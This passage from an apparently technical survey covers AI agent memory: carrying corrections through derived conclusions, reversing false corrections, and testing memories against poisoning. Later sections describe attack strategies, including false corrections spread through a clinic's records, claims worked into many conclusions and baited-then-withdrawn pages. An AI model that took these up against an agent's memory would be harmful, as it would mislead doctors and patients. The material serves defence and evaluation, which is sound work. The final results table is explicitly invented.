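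**Relevance.** Finally, the system ranks the remaining records by how well they match the question. It can reserve a few places for untrusted records so that trusted ones don't crowd them out. It should also keep conflicting records together, since a doctor who sees only one side can't tell that there is a dispute. The conflict labels, dates and sources have to go into the context with the text, because the model can't use information that stays in the database.

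These checks can still let an old error through if the agent has already copied it into another record. The treatment summary the agent wrote from the half-dose trial has its own status field, which still reads "active".

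## Carrying a correction to the conclusions drawn from the error

When the clinic's agent revokes the record of the half-dose trial, the treatment summary and dosing recommendation based on it stay active. The agent keeps using both because the journal's notice lists only the article.

*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated conclusions left in memory affect accuracy. The researchers gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 invented facts, such as whether a port was open, and made six of them wrong. The assistant used the facts to answer yes-or-no questions and stored its answers. Twenty steps after each wrong fact arrived, the researchers replaced it with the true one. They then asked 462 questions for which the memory still held an outdated conclusion. The assistant answered 90.7% correctly with that conclusion in place and 99.6%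 once it was removed. Accuracy was 99.1% when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form and length, so the errors came from the outdated content rather than the extra text.

The harm was greater on a public benchmark where each answer takes several lookups in a row. In the 38 cases where an update had made a stored intermediate answer wrong, keeping that answer cut accuracy from 92.1% to 55.3% with one model and from 97.4% to 76.3% with another. Keeping the stored answer made almost no difference in the 24 cases where it was still right.

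### Beliefs that store their reasons

AI researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" in 1979, and Johan de Kleer published a different version in 1986. *PACMI* summarizes both. Doyle's system stores the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that relied on it and have no other good reason. An AGM belief set can't support this because it doesn't record reasons.

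For each belief, De Kleer's system stores every set of assumptions that is enough to establish it. Suppose the clinic now has three trials of the half dose, A, B and C, where A is the trial from the journal. The clinic recommends the half dose if at least two of them found that it works. If all three did, the system stores three sets that each justify the recommendation: A and B, A and C, and B and C. When the journal retracts A, the system discards the two sets that contain it. The set with B and C remains, so the recommendation stands.

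| Trials in favor of the half dose | Trial lost | Trials left in favor | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | B and C | Stands |
| A, B and C | A, then B | C | Falls |
| A and B | A | B | Falls |
| A and B | C | A and B | Stands |

Retracting A can therefore overturn the recommendation or leave it intact, depending on the other trials. An agent that always withdraws the recommendation, or always keeps it, will sometimes discard good advice or give bad advice.

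The older systems worked with formal statements and were given the links between them. An agent's memories are mostly prose, so something has to work out the links first. Several repair procedures published in 2026 differ in how they get the links and in what they do with the conclusions those links lead to.

### Withdrawing everything first

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, describe the most cautious procedure. When a source changes, it works through four steps:

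1. It withdraws the source and everything the agent derived from it, directly or through other memories. The agent can't use any of these until the repair is finished.
2. It picks a way to rebuild each withdrawn memory. Code can recompute a cached result, and a model can rewrite a summary. If too little support remains, the memory stays out.
3. It selects the rebuilds that are worth their cost. It can rebuild the recommendation only if it also rebuilds the summary that the recommendation needs.
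4. It puts a rebuilt memory back into use only if the new version passes a set of checks.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair by deleting sources, correcting them or changing the tools in records from two agent benchmarks. Six existing memory systems, including mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected memories in use. MemoRepair left none, which follows from its first step as long as the links are complete. It also restored 91.1% to 94.3% as many memories as a version that attempted every possible repair, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

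Even that exhaustive version restored only 5.5% to 48.8% of the memories that had a possible repair, so most of what MemoRepair withdraws stays withdrawn. Chae and colleagues found that withdrawing every affected conclusion without re-deriving any produced slightly more wrong answers than no repair, probably because it also removed sound conclusions that the assistant needed.

MemoRepair depends heavily on complete links. When Zhao and colleagues deleted 1% of them, 17.7% of the affected memories stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. In the last step, checking only the format let through 88.6% of bad rebuilds, testing only on sample tasks let through 29.8%, and the full set of checks let none through.

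### Marking memories instead of rebuilding them

*PACMI* keeps every memory and gives it one of four states. An active memory can support current answers. A memory needs verification when something it depends on has changed. A historical-only memory is used mainly to answer questions about the past, and a superseded memory contains a value that newer evidence has replaced.

The states spread along two kinds of link. If a superseded memory *supports* a claim, the claim needs verification. If the agent *used* that claim in a decision, the decision becomes historical-only. In the clinic, the summary would need verification, and the recommendation would become historical-only. This would happen even if trials B and C still justified the half dose, because the rule depends on the type of link, not on any remaining support.

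The test had 100 cases with three questions each. The system made 3 errors (99% accuracy), compared with 29 for the best alternative (90%). Most of the advantage seems to come from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without that check, errors on the 100 such questions rose from 3 to 50. Switching off the spread of states along links raised total errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.0574).

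This is a weak test of links. Each case had only six older memories, and the search returned five records, which nearly always included the new evidence. The benchmark's annotators also supplied the links by hand, always in the same two-step chain, so the results don't show whether an agent could produce such links from its own notes. The results do support keeping the old text, since a method that rewrote outdated memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for the system that kept them.

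### Withdrawing a conclusion when the agent reads it

Tether, the memory that Wang and colleagues tested on agents that publish software packages, leaves stored conclusions unchanged. When the agent checks a package, the model that writes the memory lists the exact version of everything the package depends on. Each time the agent later reads the result of that check, code follows these links through the whole store. If anything it reaches has failed, the agent sees the result as unsettled and has to check the package again.

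Tether almost eliminated the publication of packages whose dependencies had failed, and it let the agent make 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. A simpler rule, which distrusts every earlier result after any failure, was as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. Giving the model more to read was a poor substitute for following the links in code. When agents with an ordinary memory had both the old result and a record of the failure in front of them but decided without checking, they still published 199 of 318 affected packages.

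Tether becomes less safe when links are missing. When Wang and colleagues dropped 5% of the links, agents published 5.8% of the packages whose dependencies had failed, and when they dropped 20%, agents published 21.2%. Adding false links caused needless checks but left safety unchanged, so the model that writes the memory should record uncertain links.

### Keeping a conclusion that has other support

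*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes rollback repair, a method for use after a faulty memory has already led to a wrong answer. It needs a log of everything the agent read, concluded, planned and did. The method traces the steps that followed from the faulty memory and keeps those that also have support from elsewhere. It deletes the faulty memory and can quarantine memories derived from it, hiding them from the agent but keeping them for auditors. Finally, it re-runs only the steps that affect the answer.

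In 150 test cases, rollback repair produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model decided what to repair. Rollback repair also used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the researchers asked the same question again using the repaired memory, the error returned in 26.6% of the corrected cases, compared with 12.1% for the alternative. Re-running nearly every step reduced this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. One correct answer after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is correct.

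The test for other support is also lenient, since one unaffected source is enough. Suppose only trials A and B favored the half dose and the journal retracts A. Rollback repair would keep the recommendation because trial B is unaffected, even though the clinic's rule requires two trials. Chae and colleagues adapted this test to their supply-chain assistant, where every conclusion depended on two or four facts. The adapted version repaired nothing, and the assistant made as many errors as it did with no repair.

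Wang and colleagues designed the test for conclusions that rest on several separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. Any memory could usefully adopt their rule that steps reached by following links from the faulty memory can't count as support for one another. If the clinic's summary and recommendation cite each other, the agent can't keep either one on the strength of the other.

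### Which links a repair needs

MemoRepair treats every memory derived from a corrected source as affected. Chae and colleagues measured how many such memories become wrong. They call a conclusion a structural descendant of a fact if it depended on that fact when the agent wrote it, and stale if the stored answer is wrong after the correction. With one of their two models, they counted 2,630 pairs of a corrected fact and a structural descendant, and the descendant was stale in only 682 of them, about a quarter.

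That share depends on the test's rules, which often gave a conclusion more support than it needed, but the figure for medical reviews is similar. When Xu and colleagues removed retracted trials from pooled estimates, about a fifth of the estimates changed direction or statistical significance.

Chae and colleagues then compared several ways of recording links. In each case, the repair followed the links from the corrected fact and rederived every conclusion they reached. The table gives the results for both models, averaged over chains of one to five reasoning steps.

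| Links recorded | Stale conclusions reached | Conclusions re-derived per run |
|---|---|---|
| Every fact or conclusion that the rule uses | 100% | 8.2 |
| Memories that a model chose as support | 98–100% | 5.9–6.0 |
| Random memories, with the same number of links | 66–68% | 6.2–6.3 |
| Only memories that could change the conclusion alone | 83–85% | 3.3 |

In the longest chains, the links the model chose reached only about half of the structural descendants, but at every length they reached 95% to 100% of the stale ones. The random links were just as numerous and accurate by the usual measures, so the difference came from which links the model had left out.

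The explanation is what Chae and colleagues call a certificate, a set of facts that forces a conclusion whatever the other facts are. If all three trials favor the half dose, B and C form a certificate for the recommendation. While both stand, a change to A can't affect the recommendation, so the agent doesn't need a link from A. Each of de Kleer's sets is a certificate. His system keeps all of them, but a memory of this kind needs only one at a time.

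The proof is short. Suppose a correction doesn't reach a conclusion through the recorded links. Then it hasn't changed any fact in that conclusion's certificate. Those facts still force the same conclusion, so the stored answer is still right. This works for corrections in any order, and for several at once, if three conditions hold:

- The agent drew the conclusion correctly in the first place.
- The recorded links include a certificate.
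- The repair starts with the earliest affected conclusions and uses all the current facts that the rule needs, including those without a recorded link.

The last condition matters in the clinic. Suppose the agent linked only trials A and B to its half-dose recommendation, and the journal retracts A. The link from A leads the agent back to the recommendation. If it then checks only the trials it had linked, it finds just B in favor and drops the half dose. If it checks all three, it finds that B and C support the half dose, so it keeps the recommendation and records those two trials as the new certificate.

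Chae and colleagues also simulated 20,000 random systems for each of four kinds of rule, and repairs that followed certificates left no outdated conclusions in any of them. Their model's links were slightly less reliable, but they contained a certificate for more than 99.8% of the conclusions the assistant had drawn correctly.

Recording only the decisive facts fails when all three trials favor the half dose. Losing any one of them would not change the recommendation, so none is decisive and the agent records no links. If the journal retracts A in May and another journal retracts B in June, the agent never revisits the recommendation.

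### Where the saving disappears

Some conclusions have no small certificate. If the summary gives the total number of patients cured in the three trials, that number depends on every trial, so the agent needs a link to each. The statement "three trials support the half dose" becomes false when the journal retracts A, even though the recommendation stands. A paragraph that contains several claims needs the certificates of all of them. The agent can avoid much unnecessary rewriting by storing the recommendation, the count and the total as separate records.

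Chains of lookups offer little saving either. To find out which country supplies the clinic's antibiotic, the agent looks up the manufacturer and then the manufacturer's country. If the clinic changes manufacturers, nothing else supports the old answer. On the public benchmark, updates changed 94% to 100% of the stored intermediate answers that depended on them. The model's links reached 75% to 98% of the affected answers and almost exactly the same share of the stale ones. Final accuracy was still within two percentage points of the accuracy achieved with perfect links.

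Choosing links can also use more tokens than it saves. The assistant's questions were short, so re-deriving fewer conclusions saved only 2,100 to 2,500 tokens per run, while the main model that chose the links used about 100,000. Choosing links would be more worthwhile for an agent whose conclusions take a lot of work to redo, such as pooled estimates from many trials. Otherwise, the agent can record everything it used. In the tests, extra links never made a repair miss a stale conclusion, but dropping a random tenth of the true links made repairs miss about 15% of the stale conclusions.

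### Working out the new conclusion

An agent can find a stale conclusion and still fail to replace it with a correct one. *MemShift* scores the two abilities separately. It uses a simulated year of a person's emails, meetings and other records, along with values an assistant derived from them. Some of these values follow rules the person set, such as counting someone as an important contact after a certain number of recent meetings. The clinic's requirement of two trials out of three is the same kind of rule.

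After the person changed such rules, a memory that never detected the changes gave the right value for 7.5% of the affected items. Another memory detected nearly every change and had the model Qwen3.5-9B recalculate the values, which were right for 6.7% of the items. The scores are almost the same, but the first memory needs better links and the second needs a better way to calculate.

Four open-weight models re-derived at most 25% of such changed values correctly, while exact calculation in code got at least 91% right. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 91.8% when it received every relevant record, but it used up to 44,357 tokens for a single value. With ordinary search results, it reached 50.0%. A designer should therefore have code count the trials and have the model write the explanation.

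Links also can't lead to a record that didn't exist when the agent drew its conclusion. In one version of the test, the memory monitored only the records that the model had cited for each value and others in the same group, such as an email thread. It missed 16.9% of changed values after ordinary updates and 32.4% after rule changes, mostly because a new record had become relevant. For example, a fourth trial of the half dose would have no link to the clinic's recommendation. To catch it, the agent can store the search behind the recommendation, such as "all trials of this dose for this infection", and re-derive the recommendation whenever a new record matches that search.

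### When the correction is false

All of these studies started with a true correction. If an agent accepts a false one, the error spreads along the same links, and more complete links spread it further.

Suppose an attacker convinces the agent that a patient's penicillin allergy belongs to someone else. The agent carries this false correction through to the treatment plan, the list of suitable antibiotics and a draft letter to the patient's family doctor, rewriting all three without the allergy. If it had changed only the allergy record, the other three documents would have contradicted that record. Now all four agree, and a doctor could easily mistake the agreement for corroboration.

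The agent must therefore be able to reverse a repair. It should keep the old version of every memory it changes and record which correction caused the change. Rollback repair makes reversal impossible because it deletes the original record. Tether makes reversal easier because it recomputes withdrawals at each reading instead of storing them. If someone shows that a reported failure was false and the agent corrects that one record, the results that depended on it count again at the next reading. When Wang and colleagues stored the withdrawals permanently instead, the share of packages with failed dependencies that agents published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%, because the stored values misled the model when it wrote later memories.

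Restoring a backup from before the attack isn't enough, because it would erase any true diagnosis a doctor has added since then. The agent may also have drawn new conclusions from the rewritten treatment plan. Undoing a false correction requires a second correction that follows links from the first. This works only if the agent listed the false correction as a source of every memory it rewrote.

It is better to catch a false correction before it spreads. The agent can first run the repair on a copy of its memory and list the conclusions that would change. It can then require stronger evidence when the list is longer or the changes are more serious. Louck's scale for actions, which runs from two independent sources up to a fresh authorization from the user, would work here too. A correction that changes one draft could pass the ordinary test, while one that changes the doses of forty patients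 should go to the pharmacist. The list should include only the conclusions that would change, not everything the links reach. Otherwise, a harmless correction to a widely used source would trigger the strictest test.

When the original source withdraws a claim, the stricter test should check only whether the notice is genuine. A journal can retract its own article no matter how many conclusions rest on it, so the agent shouldn't wait for other sources to agree with the retraction. It can check the notice against a second register or ask a person to confirm that the journal's site is authentic. Until the notice is confirmed, the agent can attach a warning to the affected conclusions and hold off on any irreversible action based on them.

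Attackers could try to exploit these rules by working a false claim into as many conclusions as possible, so that removing it requires a stricter test. The warnings limit the damage because they take effect before the test is complete. Attackers could also publish an accurate page, wait until the agent cites it, and then withdraw it. A method that withdraws everything linked to the page, directly or indirectly, would take sound advice out of use, at least until it rebuilt that advice. The agent can prevent this by choosing certificates made up of trusted sources wherever it can, so that withdrawing the attacker's page doesn't affect the conclusion.

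### Copies outside the memory store

Some copies are hidden in the agent's own software. Ganguly (2026), in *PLACEMEM*, points to search indexes and to caches, where the software that runs the model stores processed text to save time. Correcting the text in memory doesn't change the processed version. In a test of 48 exchanges with a simulated model, the system reused outdated material 17 times when corrections didn't reach the caches and never when they did. Ganguly then asked a very small real model 27 questions after corrections. It got all of them wrong when the corrections didn't reach the caches and all of them right when they did. The model only had to repeat an identifier from the text it received, so this is evidence that the mechanism works, but not that it improves performance on harder tasks.

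Other copies belong to the same organization but are stored on another machine. Zhao and colleagues disconnected one copy of a memory store during a repair and later reconnected it. No withdrawn memory remained in use afterwards, and the repair took 12% longer. Moving a memory to a different product is riskier because its links may not transfer. In *MemShift*'s export test, a memory that arrived with its dependency information performed as well as the original. Without that information, later changes all went undetected.

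The clinic's agent can't edit the memory of an agent at another hospital, just as a journal can't edit a PDF its readers have saved. It should keep a list of who received each record, then send each recipient a notice that identifies the record and gives its replacement. If the other agent stored the clinic as the source of its copy, it can accept the notice as a withdrawal of the clinic's own claim. If it also stored the trial's identifier, it can discover the retraction without waiting for the clinic.

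The agent should keep a similar list of who received each document it sent. If it has emailed its treatment summary to twelve doctors, correcting the stored version won't help them. It should send all twelve a new version that states what changed and why, since a doctor who gets a second summary without an explanation may not notice the different dose.

Completed actions are the hardest to correct. Wang and colleagues note that rollback repair restores only the agent's own records, and that an irreversible action in the outside world needs another action to compensate for it. If the clinic prescribed half doses in April, the agent should use its log to list the patients whose prescriptions relied on the revoked recommendation, then give the list to a doctor. It shouldn't issue new prescriptions itself, because some of the patients will have recovered, others may have changed medication, and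 a second course of antibiotics can't be undone if the correction turns out to be false.

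## Testing a memory for correctability and resistance to poisoning

Most studies of memory poisoning report the share of attacks that succeed. A memory that never changes a stored record gets a perfect score on that measure. If the clinic's agent ignored every message about the half-dose trial, no liar could mislead it, but the journal couldn't correct it either. Karunanidhi similarly objects that a low success rate can mean either that a memory resisted an attack or that the attack made the memory useless.

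Measuring accuracy without an attack is useful only if the test includes updates to what the memory has stored. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,227 cases on ten models, with and without a planted memory. A consistency check on new records cut corrupted responses from 62.6% to 20.1%, and accuracy in the clean runs fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%. But the clean runs included no later updates, so a memory that stored the opening conversation and rejected everything after it should have beaten the consistency check on both measures.

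### Scoring acceptance and resistance together

A fairer test sends the memory both true and false corrections and counts how many of each it accepts. The simplest joint score is the share of true corrections accepted minus the share of false ones accepted. A memory that accepts everything scores 0 (1 − 1), as does one that accepts nothing (0 − 0). A perfect memory scores 1, and a negative score means the memory accepts a larger share of false corrections than of true ones.

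This score can hide important differences between memories. A memory that accepts 90% of true corrections and 40% of false ones scores 0.5, and so does a memory that accepts 50% of true ones and no false ones. If the clinic receives a hundred false corrections for every true one, the first memory will accept about forty false corrections for each true one. A tester should publish both rates along with the score.

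Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu, in *Selective Rigidity*, on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, study a related problem in agents that keep up a declared identity while working with a user. They define selective rigidity as the joint ability to resist pressure that violates this identity and to accept corrections that preserve it. A longer abstract of *Selective Rigidity* gives the score as a product:

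SRS = resist rate × accept rate

Their theorem says that a gate that judges only the agent's current behavior cannot score above 1/4 + ε, where ε is a small allowance. A short calculation shows where the 1/4 comes from. Suppose that good and bad updates produce the same current behavior. The gate then accepts both at some rate a, so it resists bad updates at a rate of 1 − a. Its score is

a(1 − a) = 1/4 − (a − 1/2)²

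A square can't be negative, so the score can't exceed 1/4. The gate reaches 1/4 by accepting half of everything.

| Memory | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted | Difference | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

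The calculation assumes that good and bad updates look alike. If half of the bad ones broke an obvious rule, a gate could refuse those, accept everything else and score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues give the gate an additional signal based on the agent's trajectory, or its behavior over time. A model predicts what the agent will do next, and the gate reacts when a prediction is badly wrong or when small deviations add up. They tested this on a 70-turn benchmark that subjects the agent to social pressure, false authority and memory poisoning, followed by a recovery phase. They fixed the correct labels before the agents generated any text.

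Over 30 runs with two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the gate scored 0.260, compared with 0.239 for a random gate. The 95% confidence interval for the gate's score, 0.212 to 0.306, includes both 0.25 and the random gate's score, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal helps. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that only their gate resisted more than 15% of the pressure while accepting more than 70% of the corrections. But a gate that accepted 75% of everything at random would also do that, and it would score only 0.19.

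The trajectory of an agent's behavior may be a poor guide to whether its memory of facts has been poisoned. If the clinic's agent has relied on the half-dose trial for a year, a genuine retraction will change its behavior as abruptly as a successful lie would.

### A test in six steps

1. Invent a finding and store it in the agent's memory as a claim from its most trusted source, along with a few conclusions that depend on it.
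2. Make two copies of this setup. The finding is wrong in one copy and right in the other.
3. Send the same correction to both copies, in the same words and through the same channel. The agent should accept it only where the finding is wrong.
4. Repeat with new findings, varying the channel, the number of times the message arrives and the evidence the agent can find.
5. Record whether the agent accepts each correction, how long that takes and how many dependent conclusions are still wrong afterwards.
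6. Measure accuracy on ordinary tasks with no attack, including routine updates such as a new phone number.

Tests should use invented findings because training may already affect how a model responds to real ones. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest using unfamiliar names, or swapping which of two values comes first, to separate the effect of an old memory from the effect of training.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) is a useful template for testing the effect of the channel through which a claim arrives. The study keeps a question and a wrong answer fixed and changes who supports the answer: the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work or several sources that agree. It also varies the source's stated accuracy, and whether a lookup tool returns the answer or the user only reports that it did. Models followed the wrong answer far more often when it came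 from an apparently credible outside source than when the user believed it.

A memory test needs to present correct suggestions under the same conditions as misleading ones, or it will reward a memory that rejects every change. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) describes SycoBench-600, a benchmark that includes a correct suggestion alongside three kinds of misleading pressure.

The evidence can have three settings. Suppose the message is "The half-dose finding is wrong."

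- **The journal admits the error.** Where the finding is wrong, the journal's site has a retraction notice. Where it is right, there is no notice.
- **The journal stays silent.** The agent can find two independent trials, which contradict the finding in one copy and support it in the other.
- **No evidence is available.** The journal's site is down, and nobody has run another trial.

Without evidence, the two copies are indistinguishable, so a score far from zero would mean that the test had leaked the answer, perhaps through a date or file name. The agent's best response is to mark the claim as disputed, and the tester should count this separately from accepting or rejecting the correction.

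The setting in which the journal provides no information matters because, without it, a memory that always accepted the journal's claims would do very well. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) shows how an unreliable trusted source affects a language model that keeps learning from a stream of claims. A filter that held back claims contradicting the model's existing beliefs blocked about three quarters of 100 true updates. Letting through claims that a trusted source supported recovered true updates without admitting any lies, but the test assumed that no trusted source supported a lie. When 30% of the sourced updates came with an outdated source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%.

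### Measuring the result

The tester should judge acceptance by what the agent answers or does, because search results can be misleading. In 13 of Murshed's 42 pairwise comparisons of memory designs, the design that more often ranked the current fact first in its search results led to less accurate answers. Ranking designs by how rarely their top five results contained both the current fact and an outdated version gave the wrong order in only two comparisons. But a memory can score well on that measure by losing the current fact, so the tester also has to count how often the current fact appears.

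Logging what reached the model still helps, since it shows where a failure happened. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the amount of retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the newest statement was present every time. In that case the tester should fix how the model reads its memories, not how the system stores them. Automatic scoring needs checking too. Their scorer marked the outdated answer "rugby union" correct because it contained the correct answer, "rugby", and marked "goalie" wrong because the expected answer was "goaltender".

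A memory that stores probabilities, such as Nous, can accept a claim partially. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a model's estimate moves after each claim, and whether it moves further for claims that bring it closer to the truth. One version of this measure compares only claims about the same question from similarly reliable sources, so a model can't score well just by following the more reliable source.

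A tester can measure time to correction as the number of messages or sessions before the agent reliably gives the right answer. An average over successful corrections leaves out errors the agent never corrected, so the tester should also report how many there were.

To count stale conclusions, the tester has to question the agent about each one. The tester should also check that sound memories survived the correction. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious content in agents' memories and then had the agents repair them. A repair counted only if the malicious content was gone and every required harmless memory remained, and agents achieved this in 56.1% of poisoned cases. The researchers checked the memory itself and ignored any claim by the agent that it had deleted something.

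### What existing tests cover

Tests of outdated facts and tests of poisoning have mostly developed separately. Dash and colleagues note that standard memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval contain no attacks. A memory system can therefore do well on them by accepting every input as true.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which includes a task called FactConsolidation. In this task, an agent reads a true fact, then a contradictory version later in the history, and is instructed to follow the newer one. The best scores in the main comparison were 78% on direct questions and 28% on questions that required combining several facts. The newer versions are false in the real world, so the same sentences could serve as poison in a security test, but in FactConsolidation an agent loses points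 for resisting them.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg. The test then asks three kinds of question:

- whether the user still cycles to work;
- for a bike maintenance plan, on the assumption that the user rides every day;
- for a commuting plan for the week.

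Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models and memory systems, at 55.2% overall. When the old and new remarks concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact. CUPMEM, a prototype memory that decides which old records still hold when new information arrives, raised GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

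These questions would also work well for finding stale conclusions in a paired test, since an agent may acknowledge that a finding is outdated and still rely on it when planning. But every update in STALE is true, so the benchmark can't test whether CUPMEM would also retire a correct record because of a false update.

*Belief Memory* includes a test of recovery from errors. The researchers picked 102 badly wrong memories from an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. Each wrong memory ranked high in the search results, while the correct one didn't appear. For each memory, they prepared five valid and five misleading observations, then ran ten updates, each using one observation chosen at random.

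The BeliefMem paper reports two measures. The correction rate is the share of cases in which the correct memory ends up ranked above the wrong one, and correction steps are the average number of updates before it stays there. BeliefMem had nearly twice the correction rate of a memory that stores one conclusion at a time, and it needed 4.75 steps on average.

The test always starts from an error, so it doesn't measure how well BeliefMem protects a true memory. Under BeliefMem's published update rule, a message that supports a competing conclusion lowers the old conclusion's score to 0.25, while a new conclusion starts at 0.7 or higher. A single false message could therefore make a false conclusion outscore a true one, even if the true one had reached the maximum score of 0.99.

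MemSecBench covers both poisoning and repair, but it tests repair only after a memory has been poisoned, so it does not include attackers who request the "repair" of a true memory.

### How many trials are enough

A memory that accepts none of 192 false corrections in a test could still have a true acceptance rate of almost 2%. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of accepting none is (1 − p)¹⁹². That chance is 38% when p is 0.5%, 15% when p is 1% and 2% when p is 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval for p extends to 1.9%, where the chance falls to 2.5%.

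*Beyond Belief* (2026) shows the same effect in an audit of 150 generated news items. None were verifiably false, but the 95% interval for the true share of false items still reached 2.5%.

If each attack has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester would need about 3,700 trials without a successful attack to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.1%.

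The trials also have to be independent. If a tester repeats each of eight findings under 24 conditions, that makes 192 trials, but a memory that happens to handle those eight findings well may pass all 192. If the tester counts only the eight findings, the upper limit on the failure rate is 37%.

### Reading a results table

The following results are invented. A tester has built 192 pairs, each about a different finding. Each correction comes through one of four channels (a blog, a stranger's email, a message from clinic staff or a trusted medical database) and arrives either once or ten times. With the three evidence settings, this makes 24 conditions with eight pairs each. Three conclusions depend on each finding.

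The tester compares three memory designs. The first keeps the newest claim. The second accepts a correction only from a channel ranked as high as the journal, which in this test is the database. The third looks for evidence before changing a record, then corrects the conclusions based on that record.

| Measure | Newest claim | Source ranks | Lookup and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True corrections accepted | 192 of 192 | 48 of 192 | 93 of 192 |
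| – journal admits the error | 64 of 64 | 16 of 64 | 62 of 64 |
| – journal stays silent | 64 of 64 | 16 of 64 | 31 of 64 |
| – no evidence available | 64 of 64 | 16 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| False corrections accepted | 192 of 192 | 48 of 192 | 0 of 192 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Product | 0 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Median sessions to an accepted correction | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stale conclusions left after true corrections | 384 of 576 | 528 of 576 | 311 of 576 |
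| Ordinary questions answered correctly, no attack | 455 of 500 | 455 of 500 | 445 of 500 |

A reviewer can reject the newest-claim design at once, though it would look excellent in a test that contained only true updates.

The source-ranking design is easier to misjudge. If its developer had sent lies only through the blog, the email and the staff message, none of the 144 attacks would have succeeded. Yet all 48 lies sent through the database succeeded. The design accepted exactly as many lies as true corrections, so its difference is zero. Its product of 0.19 could wrongly suggest that it has some ability to tell them apart.

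The lookup design is clearly the best of the three, but it accepted only 31 of 64 true corrections when the journal had not admitted the error, compared with 62 of 64 when the journal had. Its developer should find out why the agent missed or discounted the independent trials. The agent accepted no corrections when no evidence was available, which is the right result provided that it marked those claims as disputed.

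Of the 311 stale conclusions, 297 belong to the 99 true corrections that the agent never accepted, and only 14 remained after the 93 it did accept, so improving its repairs would achieve little. The agent also answered ten fewer ordinary questions correctly than the other designs, but with 500 questions, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance.

It accepted no false corrections, which puts the upper limit on its error rate for them at 1.9% overall, but at 7.4% for any single channel because each carried only 48 lies. None of the lies came with a forged notice on the journal's site or a fabricated trial. Before the clinic uses this design, the reviewer should ask for another set of pairs in which the attacker controls one of the sources the agent consults.
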